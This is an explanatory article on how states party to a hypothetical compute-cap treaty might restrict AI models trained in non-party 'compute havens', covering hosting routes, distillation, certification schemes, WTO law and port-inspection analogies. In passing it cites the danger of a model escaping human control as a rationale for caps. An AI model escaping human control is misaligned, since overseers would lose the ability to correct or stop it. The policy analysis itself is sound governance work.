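# Market-access restrictions on AI models trained outside an international compute agreement

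## How a model trained outside a compute agreement reaches users inside it

A market-access restriction on AI models is a state's ban on selling, deploying or hosting a model, or products built on it, within its territory. Such restrictions matter to proposals for an international compute agreement, a treaty under which states would limit the computing power developers may use to train AI, because the treaty would bind only the states that join it.

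Suppose forty states agree to ban training any AI model on their territory with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A company then rents 10,000 AI chips in a country that has not joined, trains a model with ten times that many operations in about twelve days, and starts selling it. Insurers, software firms and students in the forty states sign up because the model is better than anything its rivals there can legally build. Nobody has broken the agreement, because the host country never accepted it and the customers have not trained anything. What can the forty governments do about the model, and would doing it make their limit effective?

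States that have joined such an agreement are parties, and the rest are non-parties. A compute haven is a non-party that hosts large computing clusters not subject to the agreement's limit. A haven-trained model is one whose main training run took place in a compute haven.

### What a compute cap limits

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train a model. It does not restrict the use of finished models. A model acquires its abilities during training, when a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through chips that gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its answers. When training ends, the weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

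Running a model takes far less computation than training it. By the usual rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with a hundred billion weights needs around 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a thousand-token answer. A training run of 10²⁵ operations uses as much computation as some fifty billion such answers. Training is also more tied to a place than a model file is. Large runs usually take place in one data centre or a few, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), although a state trying to evade a treaty could probably spread one over many sites at a price it could afford.

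Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 together in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the cap. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under two weeks, which is the basis for the twelve days in the example.

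There is no agreed compute threshold for restricting a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and finds thresholds from 10²¹ FLOP to 10²⁵ FLOP, the latter from the campaign group PauseAI. Crossing a threshold often brings closer oversight, with a ban only at a higher level. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal under the draft by Scher and colleagues but falls below PauseAI's threshold. Drafters favor training compute as a measure because it tends to rise with capability and because inspectors can find and count chips. However, it becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year.

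A cap that binds only its members fails once a developer outside the agreement can match them. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcement elsewhere, they guess that the next developer would catch up too, probably within a couple of years. Catching up requires chips and a data centre. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works through a scenario in which a non-party that had lagged far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit; the fastest frontier data centre so far was built in about four months. Only three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include export controls on AI chips, and only one restricts non-parties' access to cloud computing. Developers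 inside the agreement might also move out. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that oversight by only some countries can push AI work towards countries with less oversight.

If the cap is meant to guard against a large enough model that could escape human control, a market-access restriction does not directly address that danger, which exists in the haven whether or not anyone in a party state can buy the model. The restriction limits use of the model in party states and cuts off revenue from customers there, who would otherwise be paying for a training run that their governments forbid.

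### Four routes to a user

In the simplest route, the company keeps the model's weights on its own servers in the haven, and customers in a party state send questions and receive answers over the internet. They use either an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the company's. No copy of the model enters the party state. Orders to stop may be hardest to enforce against the developer, because it need not have an office, staff or a bank account in any party state. Governments have more control over the app store that lists the app, the banks and card companies that process the payments, and the internet providers that could block the address. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* lists limits on app availability and payments among the restrictions that still work when much else about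 a ban does not.

Many business customers do not want their data to leave the country, and for them a cloud company can load the weights onto machines in a party state and sell access from there. Chinese models already reach users this way. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps its competitors' models spread. A regulator would impose the restriction on the cloud host, which is much easier to enforce against than a developer abroad because it has large facilities and a great deal to lose. Heim and colleagues list refusing to deploy an unlicensed model among the ways a computing provider could help a regulator.

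A host knows exactly what it is running if the haven-trained model is in its own catalogue, but it sees much less if a customer rents bare machines and loads the weights itself. Heim and colleagues think a provider could tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation it is using, but would need access to the customer's code and data to learn more. An order to cloud companies would therefore remove such models from catalogues fairly quickly but leave private rentals mostly untouched, unless hosts had to question their customers. Remler (2026) proposes a milder measure in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wants the US Commerce Department to set practices for security testing at cloud providers that deploy models from developers they do not trust.

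An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can reach users without a company hosting it. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* explains that from then on users could download the model for free, modify it, and run it on their own or rented machines. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer withhold them. A government can still turn to the repository, a site such as Hugging Face where developers share models, or to whoever has already downloaded a copy, but neither route gives it much control. Tom's Hardware points out that copies spread across public repositories and file-sharing networks, and that a firm with a copy can run it in a data centre with no outside connection. The repository's legal position is also unsettled.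 A commentary in War on the Rocks calls it unclear whether platforms like Hugging Face should bear responsibility even for basic integrity checks on the models they distribute.

Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. Although their draft is otherwise strict, they judge it infeasible to prevent people from using those models and would try only to stop anyone from training them much further. They are discussing models from before the treaty, but the same reasoning applies to weights that a haven company publishes the year after. The company can still earn income from a model it has published. Remler notes that the leading Chinese developers offer their systems both through paid APIs and as free downloads.

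Finally, a haven-trained model may arrive inside another product, such as a clinic's dictation software or a car's voice assistant, and run either on the device or on a distant server. Governments can hold importers responsible for physical goods at the border and software vendors responsible for what they build. Buyers can refuse such products, but they often will not know that a haven-trained model is inside. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, with much of that use hard to track. Public bodies are the easiest buyers to instruct. When the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products, the order also covered third-party products developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies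 to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026).

In practice, these routes overlap. The clinic's software may call a model hosted by a cloud company, which downloaded the weights from a public repository. An order to the app stores would not affect the clinic's access, and an order to the cloud company would block it only until the software vendor moved the weights to its own server.

### Models made from other models

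In the routes described so far, the model crosses the border unchanged. Users can also make new models from it in two ways that a compute cap barely restricts.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. A law firm in a party state might download the haven-trained model and train it on 50,000 of its own contracts until it drafts in the house style. If the model has a hundred billion weights and each contract has 5,000 word-pieces, this takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the common estimate of six operations per weight per word-piece. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would not require the firm to report a run of that size, since monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP. The firm would comply with the cap even though nearly all of its new model's ability comes from a run that the cap would have prohibited.

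Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A software company could send a million mathematics problems to the haven's servers, keep the worked answers, and train a smaller model on them. The teacher's weights never leave the haven. Only text crosses the border, and the company trains the student in its own country, under the limit. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* describes distillation as standard practice in machine learning, so its use alone does not indicate evasion. Distillation is also hard to prove afterward. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from the American company Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the *Just Security* article on Kimi K3 quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that the dates leave little time for it.

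Both techniques raise the question of whether the product on sale still counts as the haven's model, which has to be settled before the question of who could stop it.

### The law in December 2026

No treaty capping training compute is in force, so there are not yet any compute havens in the strict sense, or any models trained in them. Such a treaty does not look close either. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the executive who had proposed pacing development conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

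Governments restrict foreign models for reasons other than a compute agreement. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October 2026, the United States had procurement bans and technical defences but no blanket ban. The DeepSeek order rests on a law about the security of federal supply chains. Bills in Georgia and Kansas would keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state government devices, according to *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Global Tech, 2025). China requires every developer, foreign or domestic, to pass a review of its model's content before offering the model to the public.

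None of these rules depends on where the chips were during training, and a developer's nationality is a poor guide to that location. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (November 2026) attributes delays to Chinese models partly to new American rules on access to overseas data centres. This suggests that some Chinese companies train abroad, since the rules would hardly matter to companies that did all their computing at home. Under a compute agreement, a rule against Chinese models would miss an American company that breached the agreement's purpose by training above the cap in a haven, and would restrict a Chinese company that complied by training below the cap in a party state.

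Proposals for dealing with models trained outside the agreement take three approaches. Under the first, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues and summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, an international body would certify countries, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The second would admit a model from any country once it had passed an inspection on arrival, much as ports inspect foreign ships. The Just Security article on Kimi K3 proposes a domestic version of this, with safety tests as the condition of entry. The third would keep chips out of non-parties' hands, as Scher and colleagues propose, and would not rely on market bans at all, because weights are so easy to copy.

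## The case for barring models from uncertified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for barring models from uncertified countries. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards for how governments oversee advanced AI and certify the countries that meet them. The IAIO itself would have no power to punish other countries, but its members would use their own laws to forbid the import or sale of AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified country.

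The plan concerns licensing rather than a cap on training runs. In one example, a certified country would license every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train large models, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could rent computing power only to licence holders. Under a compute agreement, the organisation would instead check that a country stops runs above the limit, and most of the rest of the plan could stay the same. The plan exempts AI that a state builds for its own military or intelligence services. That exemption could also stay, though it matters more under a cap.

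### Why the certificate would go to countries

Auditors could certify individual companies, as they do in forestry, but Trager and colleagues prefer certifying countries, largely because of trade secrets. To judge whether a leading laboratory works safely, inspectors might have to learn a good deal about how it builds its models, and governments fear that this knowledge would reach their rivals. Some states are believed to have obtained nuclear secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in this way. Under the plan, national regulators would inspect the companies, and the international body would inspect the regulators.

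To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. If a small country lacked the staff to monitor its companies, the organisation would do so on request and leave penalties to the country's authorities. Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared outside inspection to a lift company's regular checks, and said that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might be less credible.

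In the earlier example, a company trains a model in a non-party at ten times the limit. The host country has no limit, so it gets no certificate. The forty parties then bar the company's app and API, any copy of the model on a domestic cloud, and the clinic's dictation software that contains it, regardless of the company's nationality. Trager and colleagues' list of tasks for member states includes a broader version of the rule, an import standard under which any AI used to develop a product must have been trained in a certified country. A car would fail if its engineers had used the haven's model to write the braking software, even if the car contained no model. That version would put much of a haven's ordinary exports at risk along with its AI industry, but it would be very hard for customs officers to apply.

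The ban would help members by protecting their developers' home market, even if the haven never changed its policy. Without it, a developer that obeys the cap loses customers at home to a better model from abroad, which gives it a strong reason to lobby for the cap's repeal. Trager and colleagues fear that this kind of competition would push states into a race to the bottom on regulation. With the ban, a compliant developer would still fall behind abroad, but it would keep its customers at home. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries, and agree not to supply buyers that another member had turned away.

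Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products, but they address this difficulty only briefly, saying they expect that export-control frameworks would have to keep evolving. In the timber trade, where legal and illegal planks look alike, auditors trace the wood from the forest to the shop. Legal and illegal digital products can also be hard to tell apart, and Trager and colleagues point to techniques for marking files and detecting tampering. These techniques would help an honest seller show where a model came from, but would do little about a developer who posts unmarked weights for anyone to download.

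### Making enforcement a condition of certification

States often fail to enforce agreements because punishing a violator also harms the punisher, and each state would rather let others do it. A member country whose hospitals liked a model from an uncertified country would have a reason to delay banning it. Trager and colleagues therefore offer a stronger version of the plan, in which a country must put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter statement of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, goes slightly further and makes the import ban a certification standard from the start.

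A party that kept buying from the haven would then lose its own certificate, and the other thirty-nine would have to bar its AI products too. Punishment normally requires states to act together, but here it would happen by default unless they agreed to change the international rules. Trager and colleagues say a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

The stronger version would be harder to launch because its founders would need more political will. It could also fail suddenly. If a key state left, the remaining members would have to choose between barring that state's AI and losing their certificates. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few large markets might start a cascade that reduced the agreement to its weaker form or ended it. A successful haven could trigger those departures. Finke thinks one likely legal ground for leaving an AI treaty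 that has no exit clause is that an outsider gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have.

A further weakness, which the plan only partly addresses, is that somebody has to decide to withdraw a country's certificate before enforcement becomes automatic. That decision would fall to an international organisation. Under one design that Trager and colleagues discuss, its board would reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI. They acknowledge that the great powers' interests in AI regulation partly conflict. If the board hesitated to decertify a powerful member, it would bring back the reluctance that the rule was meant to remove.

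### Precedents in aviation and banking

The design comes from industries that already work this way, such as civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but national regulators enforce its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a country's oversight inadequate, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. This closely parallels a ban on an uncertified country's models because the agency assesses the country, not the individual airline. China and the European Union have related rules. According to Trager and colleagues, civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold.

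Flying became far safer, but those two figures cannot show how much the threat of exclusion contributed, because aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved over the same 75 years. Trager and colleagues themselves credit much of the direct effect on safety to a wider network of national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports.

Their other numerical precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and puts countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is probably the more useful precedent for a compute agreement, because it concerns governments rewriting their domestic law under outside pressure. Trager and colleagues caution in a footnote that FATF's effectiveness is hard to assess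 because trends in money laundering are. Compliance with the recommendations could double while criminals laundered as much as before. A haven could likewise pass a compute law to get its certificate and then not enforce it in its data centres. FATF tries to catch this by also grading countries on 11 practical outcomes, and Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to assess results similarly.

They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and that those enforced through trade and finance are the most likely to succeed. This evidence is broader than either precedent, but states may well attach trade penalties to the treaties they already care most about, which could explain some of the success. The shipping rules, the plan's third example, exclude individual vessels as well as putting pressure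 on governments, and their principle of no more favourable treatment is a better guide to inspecting AI models than to barring countries.

### Later proposals moved towards chips

Few later proposals have adopted the full import ban. Scholefield and colleagues report that Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, one of Trager's co-authors, suggest offering market access and a share in the technology's benefits as incentives to join a framework convention on AI. Such a treaty sets broad aims and leaves the detailed obligations to later protocols, so it could start without a ban and add one afterwards.

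*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes judging countries, but to control exports of chips rather than imports of models. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. This follows Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material in the same way. Scher and colleagues also concentrate on chips. Finke expects the members of an AI agreement to press other states to sign, but does not rely on an import ban as the means.

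Trager and colleagues give a good reason for the shift toward export controls. They write that computing hardware may be the easiest input to control because only one owner can have a given chip at a time. But an export ban doesn't affect chips a haven already owns. An import ban would still reduce what the haven could earn from them, which is why the original plan included both bans.

### What a non-party could claim under trade law

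Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements give each member certain rights in the others' markets. The parties to a compute treaty could waive those rights among themselves, but they could not remove the rights of a WTO member that stayed outside the treaty. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that import and export controls on AI are, on their face, compatible with WTO law. The exceptions they rely on could plausibly cover some restrictions on models, but it is much less certain that they would cover a ban on all models from a particular country.

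Lawyers disagree even about which trade agreement applies. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, thinks AI can fall under both. A robot containing AI is a good, while AI that supplies information to users from abroad is a service. Car navigation, which can be a phone app or a separate device, has no settled category. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* argues that classifying all generative AI as goods is untenable. On that view, a haven's API is a service, the clinic's dictation device is a good, and a file of downloadable weights could be argued either way.

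Whether a model counts as a good or a service affects what an uncertified country can claim. The GATT, which covers goods, generally forbids import bans. Under the GATS, which covers services, a member owes market access only in the sectors listed in its own schedule of commitments. The most-favoured-nation rule in both agreements requires a member to treat like products or services from all other members equally. A ban on models from uncertified countries would breach that rule unless an exception applied.

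Chander argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that governments' trade commitments can cover modern AI even if no government had it in mind when making them. When China argued that its commitments did not extend to the electronic distribution of recordings, the WTO's Appellate Body held that general terms can come to cover new technology. Chander counts at least 77 countries with commitments on data-processing services, and says a complete ban can count as a quota of zero, which breaches a market-access commitment. According to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, about 30% of market-access commitments on cross-border services carry no limitations.

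However, a haven could not rely on the data-processing commitments alone. Chander explains that a specific category normally takes precedence over a general one, so an AI that diagnoses skin cancer would probably count as a medical service, and a country that had not opened its medical sector could keep it out. It is unclear how a general-purpose model that diagnoses, translates and writes software would be classified. Only a government, not the company, could bring the case, and the obvious claimant would be the haven.

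Antigua and Barbuda, a country of under 100,000 people, won this kind of dispute against the United States over online gambling in 2005. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that American bans on remote betting served public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. An arbitrator later let Antigua retaliate by up to $21 million a year, a trivial sum for the United States. A haven might therefore win its case without regaining the market. The Appellate Body has also lacked a quorum since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel, which hears WTO cases first, has been able to block the ruling by filing an appeal that nobody can hear.

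### The general exceptions and the necessity test

If the ban breached an obligation, the parties would turn to the general exceptions. Both agreements allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, and the GATS also allows measures necessary to maintain public order. A state may not use these exceptions to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or to disguise a restriction on trade.

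In Trager and colleagues' four-part version of the test, a panel decides whether a measure is "necessary" by considering how important the interest is, how much the measure helps protect it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think the dangers of advanced AI easily meet the importance requirement and weigh heavily in favour of tolerating a severe restriction. The assessment of contribution and alternatives would depend on how the controls are designed. They conclude that controls based on international standards would probably pass, provided they effectively reduce the risks.

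That proviso is hard to satisfy, because it depends on what the ban is for. If the aim is to prevent a model from escaping human control, the ban does little directly. If the aim is to protect users, a safety test looks like a less restrictive alternative. The parties could instead say the aim is to deter training above the cap and bring the haven into the agreement. This fits the plan best, but the parties would need evidence that losing the market changes what havens do. Freely available copies of the weights would weaken the case for the ban under any of these aims.

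Critics have also long objected to rules that judge a product by how it was made. Two models may give equally good and equally safe answers even though one took ten times the permitted compute to train. Trade lawyers call such rules process and production methods (PPMs), and some have held that the WTO forbids them. Charnovitz (2002), in *The Law of Environmental 'PPMs' in the WTO*, reviewed the case law and concluded that it does not. Chander thinks the objection has less force for services, since regulators routinely license professionals by their training and methods when they cannot judge the result directly.

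Chander also sets out Charnovitz's distinction between rules based on how a product was made, rules based on the producer's characteristics, and rules based on the exporting country's law. The IAIO's ban would be of the last kind. If Malaysia had no certificate, every party would have to refuse a Malaysian company's small translation model, even if the company had trained it with a thousandth of the permitted compute.

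### The shrimp and turtle rulings

The WTO has already considered a ban built on certifying countries. American law barred imports of shrimp caught in ways that kill sea turtles and, in practice, admitted wild shrimp only from countries that the US government had certified. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles but found that the United States had applied the law in an arbitrary and unjustifiable way. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their conditions. It had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. It had also turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats that caught it had used nets with approved escape hatches for turtles.

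The United States kept the ban but changed how it worked. It agreed to accept comparably effective foreign programmes, made a serious effort to negotiate with the complainants, and admitted individual shipments caught with the approved nets. Malaysia complained again, but in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system, even though the United States still set the standard on its own.

These rulings are better for the certification plan than its critics might expect. A government may make access to its market depend on another country's policies without that country's agreement, as long as it has tried in good faith to get it. An international standard would also look less arbitrary than a purely American one. Trager and colleagues point out that the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade favours rules based on international standards and might therefore favour rules based on the IAIO's.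 But that agreement covers only goods, and under WTO case law a standards body counts as international only if all WTO members can join it, so a small founding club that chose its own members would not qualify.

The ban Trager and colleagues describe would still repeat the mistake about individual shipments, because it has no exception for a model that complies with the cap but comes from an uncertified country. The parties might also repeat the gambling mistake. They would be discriminating in favour of their own companies if they kept selling their own pre-treaty models, some of which exceed the cap, while barring models of the same size and age from the haven. A ban on models would also have to be necessary, which is a stricter legal test than the United States faced over shrimp. The exception it relied on then, for conserving natural resources, requires only that a measure relate to conservation.

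Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that AI policies that discriminate among foreign companies could breach trade rules and erode trust between governments. She notes that officials sometimes use trade to change what other governments do. The certification plan does this openly. Under the shrimp rulings, this does not make the plan illegal, but a panel would look closely at whether the parties had given the haven a fair chance to qualify.

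### The security exception

The parties might prefer to avoid these arguments by invoking national security. Both agreements allow a state to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues emphasise that wording, which seems to let the state decide what is necessary.

Panels have read the exception more narrowly. It applies only in listed circumstances, the most relevant being a war "or other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 ruling on Russia's restrictions on goods in transit, the panel decided for itself whether such an emergency existed. According to Sekine, it defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and said that political or economic differences were not enough. Sekine concludes that the EU's AI Act could not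 rely on this part of the exception in peacetime. A later panel, in a dispute over American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, said that an emergency need not involve military interests, but still rejected the American defence.

Parties to a compute agreement would have a stronger argument than the EU, because they would have signed it out of fear of a catastrophe. If the haven were training something that the parties' own experts considered a threat to human survival, a panel might well find a crisis. The panel would have a harder time finding one if the haven only rented out data centres and had produced nothing dangerous so far, but the plan would bar that country's models too.

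The exception also covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain international peace and security, even without an emergency. If the Security Council ordered states to exclude haven-trained models, the legal problem would largely disappear, but any permanent member could veto such an order. An ordinary compute treaty would not have the same legal effect.

### A ban by country compared with a rule for every model

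If the parties dropped certification and applied one safety test to all models, including their own, the policy would be much easier to defend. Sekine examines the EU's AI Act, which sets the same requirements for suppliers from every country, and finds that the Act might conflict with market-access commitments but could be justified under the general exceptions. The EU would still have to show that the Act contributes enough to its aims to outweigh the restriction on trade, and that no less restrictive measure would achieve them. In sectors that a member has opened, the GATS also requires technical standards to be no more burdensome than necessary. But a safety test would not enforce a compute cap, because a model trained with ten times the permitted compute could pass it and go on sale.

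The parties could instead forbid the sale of any model trained above the cap, wherever the training took place. This rule would closely match the agreement's purpose, since it would admit the small translation model and exclude the haven's giant one. A haven could still complain that the rule affected only foreign models, since no domestic developer could lawfully build one so large, and Sekine points out that a rule can discriminate in practice while treating everyone alike on paper. But the parties would have a good answer, because their own developers are forbidden even to train such a model.

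A rule that admits any model proven to be below the compute cap poses a serious problem for the ban by country, because a trade panel would look for a less restrictive alternative of this kind. The parties' best reply is that the rule would not work. A shrimp exporter can document which net a boat used. But if nobody outside an uncertified country can check how much compute went into a model, its developer could report any figure, and only a government with inspectors in the data centres could confirm it. The ban by country is therefore easiest to justify if outsiders cannot verify how individual models were trained. A developer in an uncertified country that could prove its model was below the cap would have a strong case for being let in.

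## The case for inspecting every model on arrival, as ports inspect ships

A ship from a country outside a maritime treaty can use the ports of countries inside it, as long as the ship meets the treaty's standards when inspected. If the parties to a compute agreement copied this, they would judge each model separately, and the small Malaysian translation model that the certification plan excludes could be admitted. Governments adopted port inspection because they found they could not rely on the countries where owners register their ships.

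### Flags of convenience

Every merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registered it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, that country, the flag state, must make sure that the ship is sound and its crew qualified, wherever it sails. But owners can choose a country for its light rules and low fees, often without doing any other business there. This is called a flag of convenience. *Flags of Convenience and Port State Control* (Casagrande, 2017) cites a list of such flags by the International Transport Workers' Federation that includes Panama, Liberia, and landlocked Bolivia and Mongolia. Panama's registry claimed more than 8,000 ships in 2015, or 18% of the world fleet.

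A flag state has little reason to be strict. It earns fees from registration, and an owner who dislikes its surveys can move to another flag. Many ships rarely visit their flag state, so it often leaves the surveys to private classification societies, which the owners pay. If a tanker breaks up, the oil usually reaches another country's beaches. The Amoco Cadiz in 1978, the Erika in 1999 and the Prestige in 2002 all polluted French or Spanish coasts, and all three flew flags of convenience. The Erika was old, but RINA, a prestigious Italian classification society, had certified it.

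A compute haven would have similar incentives, since it would earn money from its data centres while other countries shared the danger from the models. Its legal position would differ because it would not have accepted any rules. Panama and Liberia have joined the main shipping treaties, and the complaint against them was that they did not enforce the rules. Port inspection covers both cases, but it needs an extra rule for ships from countries that have not joined the treaties.

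### How a port inspects a ship

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they enter. *Port State Control*, a guide from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, calls it a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. Fourteen European governments agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, and there are now nine such regional agreements. The IMO updates its common procedures for inspectors every two years. The latest edition, from late 2025, keeps the sequence of the 2023 one, according to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026).

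Ports inspect only some of the ships that arrive. In the Paris MoU region, a shared database gives each ship a risk rating based on its type, age, past defects, and the records of its flag, operator and classification society. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, while a low-risk ship may go two or three years between inspections. Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are exempt.

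The boarding officer first checks the certificates, which show that the flag state or a classification society has surveyed the ship. If they are valid and the ship looks well kept, the inspection normally ends there. To go further, the officer needs "clear grounds" for believing that the ship does not match its papers or that the crew do not know essential procedures. A missing certificate, a badly corroded hull or a complaint from a sailor is enough. The officer can then test the equipment and have the crew run a drill. The Bahamas Maritime Authority, whose own registry is on the union federation's list, warned owners that the new edition leaves much less room for "paper compliance", where the documents are in order but the crew cannot work the equipment.

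Small faults can wait until departure or the next port. If the ship is unsafe to sail, or threatens serious harm to the sea, the officer detains it. Detentions in the Paris MoU region rose to 4.18% of inspections in 2025, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026). The port informs the flag state and lets the ship go once the owner has fixed the defects. If the port has no suitable yard, the ship may sail to the nearest port that has one. A state that detains a ship without good reason owes the owner compensation.

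Regional agreements add a heavier penalty for repeated failures. In September 2024, Italian inspectors at Chioggia detained the OLGA S, a ship flagged in St Kitts and Nevis, for the third time. Inspenet reported that the ship was then banned from every port and anchorage in the Paris MoU region for three months, except in emergencies. Further detentions can bring longer bans.

### No more favourable treatment

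The principle of no more favourable treatment requires parties to a shipping treaty to hold the ships of non-parties to the same standards in port as the ships of parties. This keeps owners from escaping the treaty by registering their ships in countries that have not joined it. The principle appears in Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, and in the 1978 protocol to SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea. It is also in the conventions on crew training (STCW, 1978), toxic hull paints (2001) and ballast water (2004), and in the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006.

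Inspecting ships on arrival places no new obligations on states that have not joined the treaty. A state has authority over its own ports and may set conditions for ships that choose to enter. These conditions also protect owners who comply. Without them, a company that paid for trained officers and pollution equipment would compete in its home port with one that paid for neither. Similarly, without inspection of models, a developer that obeys a compute cap would compete in its home market with larger models trained outside the agreement.

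Ships from non-parties usually arrive without the treaty's certificates, because their governments don't take part in the system that issues them. Under the IMO's procedures, the inspector must be satisfied that the ship and crew pose no danger to the people on board and no unreasonable threat to the marine environment, but is not required to turn the ship away for lacking certificates. Other documents can count as evidence. If the ship falls short of the treaty's aims, the port can impose whatever restrictions are needed to bring it to a comparable level of safety.

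Suppose a tanker from a country outside MARPOL reaches Rotterdam without an oil pollution certificate. The inspector has no survey that the treaty recognises, so he checks the filtering equipment, the tanks and the log of oil transfers, and reads any survey report the owner has from a private classification society. If everything works, the tanker can leave with its next cargo. The standard is the same as for a Dutch tanker, but the inspection is harder because no country in the treaty has certified the ship.

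### The same rule for AI models

The forty states that have agreed to a compute cap could apply a similar rule before anyone hosts a model or sells access to it. The developer would submit safety test results and a training record showing where the model was trained, which chips were used and for how long, how many operations the training took, and which earlier models it built on. If the model was trained in one of the forty states, that state's regulator would already have monitored the data centre and could issue a certificate, which the other thirty-nine would normally accept.

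The haven's developer would have no such certificate. It could still apply, but inspectors would test the model themselves and ask for evidence supporting the training record, such as the data centre contract and computing logs. If they refused the model, all forty states would keep it out. A joint refusal matters even more than in shipping, because a cloud company in one party state can serve customers in all the others.

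The parties probably could not inspect every model, although the idea is appealingly simple, because developers constantly publish variants of existing models, most of them small. Ports face a similar problem and use risk ratings to choose which ships to inspect. AI inspectors could likewise concentrate on models with many users or unusual abilities, and on those whose developers had given false information before. But they would also need a way to notice a dangerous model whose developer had understated its abilities, and a rating based mainly on the developer's own figures would not provide one.

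### The EU AI Act

The nearest existing law is the European Union's AI Act. Article 2 applies it to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The law firm Freshfields lists the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which include offering it through an API, a cloud service or a public repository. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the duties also apply when a model is part of another system. The Act therefore covers all four routes by which a haven-trained model could reach users.

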